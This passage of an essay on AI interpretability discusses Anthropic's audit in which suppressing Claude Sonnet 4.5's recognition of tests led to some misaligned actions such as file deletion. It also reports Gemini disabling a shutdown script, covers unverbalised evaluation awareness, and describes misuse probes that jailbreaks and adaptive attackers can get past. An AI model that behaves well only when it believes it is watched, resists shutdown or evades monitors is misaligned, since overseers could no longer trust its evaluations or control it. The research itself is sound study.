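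| Test set | Unsteered model remarks on a test | Unsteered model misbehaves | Model misbehaves after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. This reduced the remarks about tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that an arbitrary disturbance to the model wouldn't have caused the misbehaviour. The control is less informative about the four contrast directions, because the researchers matched the random features in size to the other features but didn't standardise the size of the contrast directions.

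The audit's figure of 8 or 9% was the highest of 14 results, so people overstate the finding when they say, as they usually do, that the true rate of misalignment was about 8%. If every direction had a true rate of 4%, and chance affected each result independently, the highest of the 14 would typically be 7 or 8%. Picking the highest result can't explain the whole effect, because all ten random features had a rate of zero. But the figure describes how one altered model responded to 100 artificial prompts, which closely resembled prompts that Anthropic had used in training, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves for its users.

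### What the audit established

The theory that Sonnet 4.5 simply behaves well failed to explain its perfect score. The theory that it knows when it is in a test did better, because it correctly predicted the result of an intervention, which is the most demanding of the four grades of success. This required very little knowledge of the mechanism. The researchers needed some candidate directions and had to know which way to push along them, but they didn't need to know which cues reveal a test to the model, which parts of the network detect those cues, or how recognizing a test leads to a refusal.

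Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand the mechanism. It suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, and it found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone. There are other possibilities:

- The directions may have carried something about ethical behaviour along with the idea of a test. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since none of the contrasting prompts mentioned good or bad conduct.
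- Stating that a situation is a test may restrain the model more than the underlying recognition does.
- The subtraction may have damaged the model's reasoning. In the steered run, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves of its own accord.

The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody interferes with them. They took ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and used the features' activity to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. So these features explain little of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour, even though subtracting them can change that behaviour.

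Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. The honeypot results support this only weakly, because 9 failures in 100 can't be distinguished statistically from 11. The research sabotage test is better evidence, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in it more than 40% of the time. Sonnet 4 was tested with nothing subtracted, and Anthropic expects that its other models are also sensitive to recognising tests, so a like-for-like comparison might have favoured Sonnet 4.5 even more. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, was more cautious and said it couldn't rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

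The method has become a regular part of Anthropic's audits. Anthropic repeated the steering test on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That February, it also described its interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

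### Google DeepMind's change of approach

The audit impressed Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025 the team announced that it was giving up this goal for what it called pragmatic interpretability. In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing to the audit, but that subtracting the difference between two prompts had worked.

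This slightly understates what the older tools contributed. Ten of the 14 directions were autoencoder features, and an autoencoder had helped draw the researchers' attention to test recognition. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of at least two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The case still supports Nanda's main point that nobody needed anything close to a complete account of the network.

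His team now organises its work around proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models to measure progress toward a more distant goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, for example, the task might be to make a current model stop treating an artificial scenario as a test. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, often two weeks, they should look for a task that shows whether they have found something true and useful.

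The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct a network's activations more accurately from a small number of features. The scores improved, but Nanda says the team learned little about whether the technique was useful. It learned more by testing predictions. For instance, the researchers expected a probe built from a few understandable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. That counts against a realist reading of the features, because a probe that used the network's own concepts should have generalised better. It doesn't refute that reading, since the autoencoder may have found the right concepts and reproduced them badly.

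Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model. Simple probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the network. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told it in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This result supported the high-level theory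 that the model was confused about its instructions over the much more alarming theory of self-preservation, and the researchers reached it without examining the model's activations.

### Probes in a deployed model

Google also uses probes in its products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because such requests resemble the questions people ask when defending a system. A second language model could check every prompt, but that might double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

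The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The simplest kind of probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, *w* is the direction that training found, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose that 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.92 and the probe raises the alarm. If the same request is buried in a document of 20,000 tokens, the average is about −0.09 and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring short stretch of text, so that harmless material can't dilute the signal.

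This repair required understanding how the probe works, but it left unexplained how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. The combined system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while sending on fewer than 10% of prompts. The results informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

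The probes needed both a better design and varied training data to perform well on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Even then, they didn't fully handle long exchanges or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Kramár and colleagues doubt that anyone can solve this problem completely, so the probes are one layer of protection among several.

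Probes also don't provide a way to fix what they detect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering did not correct the hallucinations in any of the seven models tested. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the confidence expressed in the model's output was at least as good a guide to hallucinations as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage was that it gives a warning before the model has written anything.

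### Changing a state without being able to read it

Test recognition presents the opposite problem, because researchers can influence it more easily than they can detect it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In six openly available models, activity along this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. AUC is the concordance index for two categories, so 0.5 is again chance.

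But the probe's scores barely predicted when a model would say it was being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these statements at least as well. Still, Heidari and colleagues steered four models along the probe's direction, and all four made such statements more often. The probe may have detected another difference between the two kinds of text, such as their format, or it may have detected a recognition of being tested that the models rarely mention.

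Researchers could decide between these explanations only if they knew when a model had recognised a test, and normally they don't. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a case where they would know. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught Qwen to add the symbol to its own answers without discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using methods built on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant.

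No method was reliable. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. A technique that translates activations into the words they are likely to produce reached 0.72, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. All three were close to chance on one of the four sets.

One direction, again built from contrasting prompts, shows the difference between reading and changing especially well. On real users' messages the model produced the symbol 15% of the time. Steering towards the idea of a test raised this to 38%, and steering away from it lowered it to 1%. When Donnelly and colleagues used the same direction as a probe on those messages, its AUC was 0.48. (They steered at six layers but read from one at a time, which may explain part of the gap.)

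This can happen because a strong push along a direction may trigger a response that the network normally produces by some other route. Similarly, pressing the test button on a fire alarm will empty a building, but watching the button won't show whether there is a fire. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the model ordinarily keeps the information in that direction.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on exam-style questions, and the model tended not to use it when the original model would have remarked on a request's suspicious purpose. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes could be cases that the model failed to mark with the symbol.

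Good readings of models' internals are increasingly needed, because what models say about tests is becoming a less reliable guide to whether they recognize them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5.

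Misuse probes work better largely because people can check their answers. A person can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for help with an attack, so developers can label thousands of examples and count the probe's errors. They can't label examples this way when the question is whether a model silently recognised a test, and they have a similar shortage of known cases for testing deception probes. A theory without a mechanism is much safer to use when its users would find out if it failed.

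### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print occasional messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they can mislead. A programmer who opens a debugger and watches the program run often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when different explanations predict the same behaviour.

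The Sonnet 4.5 audit illustrates his point. Subtracting the direction for the model's recognition that it is being tested could produce a few misaligned actions in 100 because the recognition normally reminds the model of its ethical principles, because the direction also encodes ethics, or because the subtraction damages the model's reasoning. These explanations call for different responses. If the model needs the reminder, further training might make its principles salient everywhere. If the subtraction damaged its reasoning, there may be nothing to repair. An account of how the recognition affects the decision would help to tell the explanations apart, but another steering run of the same kind probably would not.

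Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Similarly, a program fault can easily return if someone made it disappear by changing settings without learning its cause. Knowing why a method works matters more if future systems differ greatly from current ones.

Gao thinks progress towards full understanding is measurable. For instance, researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the network still performs the task. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team has explained similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in small networks that it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone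 has devised.

A reply to Gao's essay contends that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Even an answer to a single question about a model would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere undermines it. This is harder because some parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables others. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have criticized the search for mechanisms on related grounds. Another reply defends Gao, arguing that developers who train a model against a simple signal, such as a probe's score, teach it to hide what the signal detects, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct it directly.

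Another objection is to choosing research by its expected near-term impact. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolutionary theory would make possible, and a demand for useful results within a few years might have led them to work on something else. The pragmatists answer that researchers easily fool themselves, and that without regular tests they can't tell a deep idea from a dead end. Both points seem right to some extent, which is a reason for different groups to take different approaches.

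Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in 2025 for studying models' internals in depth. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would find a wide range of faults before a model was released. Anthropic's comparison of early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 was a modest step in that direction, since it could reveal changes nobody had thought to look for.

### Research strategy and justification

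Much of this disagreement is about how researchers should spend their time, which is a separate question from whether a theory without a mechanism can justify a safety decision. Someone could agree with Nanda that complete reverse engineering is a poor use of time and still hold that nobody should release a very dangerous model on the basis of probes and steering. A researcher could also devote a career to Gao's programme and be content for Google to run its misuse probes in the meantime.

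If a full mechanistic account is too hard to find, researchers would be wise to work on something else, but the difficulty doesn't make their existing evidence any stronger, as people sometimes assume. A developer whose evidence is too weak might have to restrict the model or accept a risk that it can't measure. Decisions made without a mechanism can still be justified, even though mechanisms are valuable. For example, Google can count how many attacks its probes miss on labelled prompts, and those counts can justify using the probes on similar prompts even if nobody ever explains how Gemini works internally.

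How much a theory must establish also depends on whether it is used to question a system's safety or to support it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the theory of test recognition gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a reassuring score. For that purpose, the theory only had to be a credible alternative explanation with some evidence behind it, so the rival explanations of the steering result mattered little. If the steered model had behaved perfectly, Anthropic might have wanted to use the experiment in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It would then have had to show that the subtraction removed the recognition and that no other route from recognition to good behaviour remained. A drop in the number of remarks about tests could not have established either point.

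## The argument from irreducibility

Someone who relies on a high-level theory can argue that it is unreasonable to demand its mechanism. According to this argument, a large network has so many interacting parts that its behaviour has no short derivation from them. High-level theories are then the only ones people can use, so nobody should fault them for lacking a mechanism, just as nobody faults weather forecasters for not following individual molecules.

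The premise can mean three different things, which the argument tends to run together.

| Claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computational irreducibility | Predicting the system much faster than by running it | A complete account of how each step works |
| Hardness of finding circuits | An efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit behind a behaviour | Efficient answers to easier questions, and better luck with the networks people actually train |
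| Explanatory autonomy | The demand that every good high-level explanation follow from facts about the parts | Whether a given high-level explanation is any good |

### Systems without a shortcut

Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, explain that finding the state of an irreducible system after a million steps requires working through every step or doing an equally demanding computation. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to model.

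His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, a cell turns white if it and its neighbours are all the same colour, or if only its left neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black. With a suitable starting row, this automaton can carry out any computation that any computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its long-run behaviour.

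Yet the rule, which takes two sentences to state, is a complete mechanistic account of the automaton. A system can therefore be irreducible even when people understand its mechanism perfectly.

Irreducibility is also an awkward premise for defending a successful high-level theory, because it rules out any theory that quickly and accurately predicts everything a system does. If a persona theory predicts a chatbot's refusals well, the refusals are to that extent not irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

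It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and a developer who wants to know how it will answer a prompt can run it. The harder problem is that there are too many prompts to test them all. Irreducibility could matter more for an agent that works for hours, because each token it writes affects the next. But irreducibility is difficult to prove even for automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110.

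### A coarse description worked by hand

Israeli and Goldenfeld object that Wolfram's pessimism assumes people need exact predictions, when they usually want only a broad outline. In the longer *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they group an automaton's cells into blocks, replace each block with a single cell, and look for a new rule that keeps the coarse row matched to the original as both evolve.

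Rule 105 is simple enough to do by hand. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and let ⊕ stand for exclusive-or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. A value combined with itself therefore cancels: *a* ⊕ *a* = 0. Rule 105 turns a cell black when an even number of the three cells are black:

*a*′ₙ = 1 ⊕ *a*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ *a*ₙ ⊕ *a*ₙ₊₁

To take a second step, apply the rule to its own results. The four 1s cancel. The neighbours *a*ₙ₋₁ and *a*ₙ₊₁ each appear twice and cancel too, while *a*ₙ appears three times, which leaves one:

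*a*″ₙ = *a*ₙ₋₂ ⊕ *a*ₙ ⊕ *a*ₙ₊₂

Now divide the row into pairs and replace each pair with its exclusive-or, *b*ₖ = *a*₂ₖ ⊕ *a*₂ₖ₊₁. Combining the two-step formula for both members of a pair gives

*b*″ₖ = *b*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *b*ₖ ⊕ *b*ₖ₊₁

This is rule 150, so two steps of rule 105 on the cells are exactly one step of rule 150 on the pairs. Israeli and Goldenfeld use the opposite convention, colouring a coarse cell black when its pair matches, but the result is the same. The table shows how two starting rows of eight cells evolve, with the ends of each row joined to make a ring.

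| | Row A | Row A, coarse | Row B | Row B, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 10 00 11 | 1 1 0 0 | 10 10 00 11 | 1 1 0 0 |
| After two steps of rule 105 | 00 11 01 10 | 0 0 1 1 | 11 00 01 01 | 0 0 1 1 |

Anyone who knows only the coarse start, 1 1 0 0, can apply rule 150 once and get 0 0 1 1 without looking at the cells. But the rows differed in two cells at the start and six at the end, even though their coarse descriptions matched throughout. Nobody could use the coarse description to tell whether the first cell is black.

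Rule 105 behaves simply, so it doesn't show that coarse-graining works for an irreducible system. Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained rule 110, in blocks of five cells, counting a block as black if it was 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so it can appear only in the starting row, and every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. This description stays exact forever but is almost useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. *Prediction* (2010), a later review, makes the result sound better than it is by calling the coarse-grained rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable".

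A more interesting case is an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other automaton. Albert and Culik, who invented it, left part of its rule undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting the cell keep its colour. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a coarser automaton with four colours. This coarse description captures three kinds of lasting structure in the original, but nothing in it ever changes, so all of the original's computation must happen in the detail it leaves out.

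An irreducible system can thus have a predictable coarse description, which helps the case for high-level theories. But the same examples show that the description discards detail that can matter a great deal. Rule 146 looks random, but its black regions shrink in a simple way when cells are grouped in blocks of three and a block counts as black only if all three cells are black. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small piece of the starting row that this description ignores. The effect on the cells spread without limit, but the coarse description stayed the same.

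They also imagine an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows a much simpler rule. A perfect theory of the digits could contain nothing about the letters. Similarly, a theory of a chatbot's manners might predict its tone in every conversation but not whether the code it writes contains a security hole.

### Why the coarse rules can be trusted

Israeli and Goldenfeld know that their coarse rules will never fail because they checked them against the original rules. When cells are grouped in pairs, the next state of a coarse cell depends on six original cells, which have 64 possible patterns. Any two patterns that look the same in coarse terms must give results that also look the same, and a single exception makes the coarse rule fail. Someone who had only watched the coarse rows could have predicted them very well without being sure there were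 no exceptions.

So in these examples, the mechanism justifies complete trust in the high-level description. That doesn't mean every high-level theory needs such a proof, but people who cite the automata to defend a theory without a mechanism are relying on cases where the justification came from a mechanism.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 automaton rules, and they don't know whether the other 16 failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. By grouping cells only in pairs, they could reduce about a third of the rules to another two-colour rule. The same reduction worked about once in 16 million attempts on random four-colour automata.

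An elementary rule contains only eight bits of information. These determine the whole table for pairs of cells, which takes 128 bits to write out, so the table is highly regular, and the regularities make a coarse description possible. The table grows at larger scales but is still determined by the same eight bits, so Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly all automata have a coarse description at some scale. They limit their optimism about prediction to "systems whose complexity is the outcome of very simple rules". A language model's arithmetic is simple, but its behaviour also depends on an enormous number of trained weights, and nobody has shown that its large-scale behaviour is equally regular.

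### The difficulty of finding circuits

The hardness claim is about the search for a mechanism. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is in multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of every layer of a language model. One of their questions was whether a given network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons for a given input. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed.

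A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, in this case by running the proposed circuit. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and efficient methods can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

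The problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit means showing that no input is an exception. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on a test set often fail on other inputs.

However, they also found useful questions that are easy to answer. One is how to find a sufficient circuit together with a single neuron whose removal breaks it. A researcher can remove a network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. This must happen at some point, because the full network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't, and it takes at most 100 removals in a network of 100 neurons. The circuit is the last neuron removed plus all the neurons that remain. It may contain many neurons that do nothing, but at least one matters. A popular automated method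 works in much the same way, which may be why it often finds something interesting but rarely the smallest circuit.

All these results are about the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a useful comparison with training. In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units can be given weights that classify a set of examples correctly. Training is therefore intractable in the worst case, but people train enormous networks every day because they don't need perfect weights and the cases they meet aren't the worst ones. Circuit discovery might also turn out to be tractable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against trained networks having the kind of structure that would make it easier, but that their results "should not paralyze" the field. More recent work, such as *Formal Mechanistic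 Interpretability* (2026), aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Neuroscientists have similar results. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose that people have reverse-engineered a circuit only if they can find, without trying every possibility, the smallest set of interventions that would give it some desired behaviour. Under certain assumptions no algorithm can do this in general, but Gurushankar and Grover describe particular systems for which it can be done. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove that finding the neurons a behaviour depends on is extremely hard for one class of circuits, because those circuits are extremely hard even to simulate. That difficulty doesn't arise for language models, since a developer simulates one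 whenever somebody sends it a prompt.

None of these results favours high-level theories. "This model never helps anyone build a weapon" is a claim about every possible input, and stating it in everyday words doesn't reduce the number of inputs. A researcher who can't check a circuit on all of them has the same problem with the high-level theory.

### Explanations at their own level

The physicist Philip Anderson and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that higher-level sciences have their own laws and concepts, which scientists can use without first deriving them from physics. This is a claim about explanation, not computation. Fodor's defence of these "special sciences" depends on the separate argument from multiple realisability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that low-level explanations of a neural network may likewise be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They compare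 this to the open question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

The hardness results that are easy to combine with this claim may not apply to AI models. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that understanding a neural circuit from its parts can remain intractable even without practical obstacles, and discussed what this means for the dispute between scientists who start from the parts of a mind and those who start from its functions. Two years later, Adolfi and colleagues wrote that these proofs dealt with abstract biological networks and can't inform the search for circuits in artificial ones.

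Explanatory autonomy seems right, but it shows only that a theory can be good without a mechanism. Showing that a particular theory is good takes other evidence. Engineers are right to trust thermodynamics, whether or not anyone has derived it from particle physics, because people have tested it for nearly two centuries in a huge range of conditions. The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, was also a high-level theory. If high-level theories don't need a derivation, the caloric theory didn't need one either, but it was still false.

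### Compression and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the argument to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can only work with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model this way would mean compressing it by a factor of a billion. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if this were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place. They quote a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

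Requiring an explanation to fit in one paragraph is too strict. No biologist could explain a mouse in a paragraph, yet biologists know a great deal about how mice work. Potts (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and argues that networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a little too optimistic, since people designed the training process but not the resulting weights. Potts also admits that he can't yet point to a clear success for interpretability in AI safety.

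Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases that no simple rule covers. Compressing the model into an explanation loses these cases, which are often where the risks arise. Their example is DeepMind's attempt to explain how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does a particular task. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of neurons that seemed responsible. When they changed the format of the task slightly, these neurons performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

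This is a good objection to treating a neat circuit as a complete explanation, but it applies equally to high-level theories. "The model is honest" is a far more compressed description than any circuit. A probe for honesty reduces thousands of activations to one score, discarding nearly everything the network computed. If compression loses the edge cases, these descriptions should lose at least as many. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that people who look for an explanation search for general patterns and may overlook the exceptions. That warning also applies to people who describe a chatbot as a helpful character, because they too are looking for a general pattern.

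Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, and they report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. Direct measurements of whether a model meets a safety objective cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so they usually miss edge cases. Google's misuse probes, for instance, read activations directly and still do little to stop attackers who adapt to them. This weakens a reply that Hendrycks and Hiscott could make, which is that developers don't need an explanation if they can set a safety objective and measure whether the model meets it.

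They also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. Another explanation is that the network has redundant parts that take over. A developer would want to know which explanation is true before relying on a repair, because a network that can compensate for a missing layer might also restore a harmful behaviour that the repair had removed.

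The comparison with the weather has the same weakness. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because their effects average out, and they learn the next day whether the forecast was right. The inputs to a language model don't average out in this way, because some users search for the rare wording that gets round a safeguard, and once they find it they can use it as often as they like.

### The principle of explanatory optimism

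Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect the mechanisms to be easier to understand than the number of weights suggests. A network can generalise to data it was not trained on only by exploiting regularities. In their sense, a set of observations has structure if someone can describe the process behind it more briefly than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a table of a pendulum's positions, however long the table is. A network trained on random data may memorise its examples, but it has no regularity to learn, so it doesn't generalise. A network that does generalise should therefore contain some compressible structure.

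Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand this structure. The strong form covers everything that is important for the network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of the important behaviour. People may need time, good explanations and memory aids. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but can't be made intelligible to a person by any explanation.

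Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for the conjecture. Several of its terms still need definitions, including "most". The step from compressible to understandable is also uncertain. As they note, a zip file is a compressed version of a document, but it is no easier to understand.

The disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott may be smaller than it looks. A model that can name the capital of every country has to store a long list that no insight will shorten, but the procedure for looking up a capital and putting it in a sentence could be short. Many of those terabytes could hold such lists, while the procedures that determine when to use them are simple enough to explain. Safety decisions usually depend on questions about the procedures, such as when a model refuses a request, although nobody knows how neatly procedures and lists separate in a real network.

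Even if the weak conjecture is true, edge cases remain a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. If researchers understood 99% of a model's important behaviour, the dangerous part might be in the other 1%. The conjecture is a reason to keep looking for mechanisms, but it doesn't guarantee researchers will find the ones they need.

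### From costly mechanisms to reliable theories

If the defender of high-level theories is right so far, and a full mechanistic account of a large model would take more resources than anyone has, then nobody should blame researchers for not having one. But their high-level theory could still be unreliable. Similarly, a doctor without an X-ray machine isn't to blame for the missing X-ray, but still doesn't know whether the patient's arm is broken.

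The argument also supports rival theories equally. If a network's complexity means we need not give a mechanism for the theory that a chatbot is honest, we also need not give one for the theory that it is honest only when it recognises a test.

The difficulty of giving a full account doesn't show that a partial one is infeasible, either. To find out whether the steering in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit had damaged the model's reasoning, for example, researchers would need to know what one intervention did on a hundred prompts, not the smallest circuit for every possible input.

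## The argument from multiple realisability

Multiple realisability, the premise behind Fodor's special sciences, is the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same high-level state or function. Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* mentions brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials as things that might all be pain. If they all are, the laws worth knowing are about pain, and working out how one kind of creature produces it teaches us little about pain in general.

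An instrumentalist can use the same argument about AI models. If many mechanisms could lead a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, a theory of refusal should cover all of them. A safety team would then waste its time tracing the circuit in one network, since the next network may use a different one. Unlike the argument from irreducibility, this one doesn't depend on mechanisms being hard to find.

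### Octopuses and money

Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967 against the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) quotes his challenge to anyone who holds this view about pain. They must name a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam argued that no such state exists.

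Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the point to every science above physics. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum, passing dollar bills or signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or".

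Fodor thinks this prevents economists from reducing the law to physics. To reduce a law that *S*₁ events bring about *S*₂ events, they would need bridge laws that match *S*₁ to a physical kind *P*₁ and *S*₂ to a physical kind *P*₂, and a law of physics by which *P*₁ events bring about *P*₂ events. But no law of physics is about wampum-or-dollars-or-cheques. Fodor adds that whether the events a generalisation covers have anything physical in common is often "entirely irrelevant" to how well it is confirmed. An instrumentalist about AI needs this claim about evidence more than the claim about reduction, because it would allow a safety team to count a theory's successes as evidence for it without asking which mechanisms produced them.

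The last step of the argument is a mistake, because studying one mechanism can be useful even if there are many others. McGrath and Russin (2024) reject this step in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, though they think multiple realisability does support the claim that mental states are not identical with types of brain state. They use chess as an example. People can play with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But an observer who didn't know the rules could learn a lot from a carved set. The eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. This is a good clue even though a set of coconuts might not provide it.

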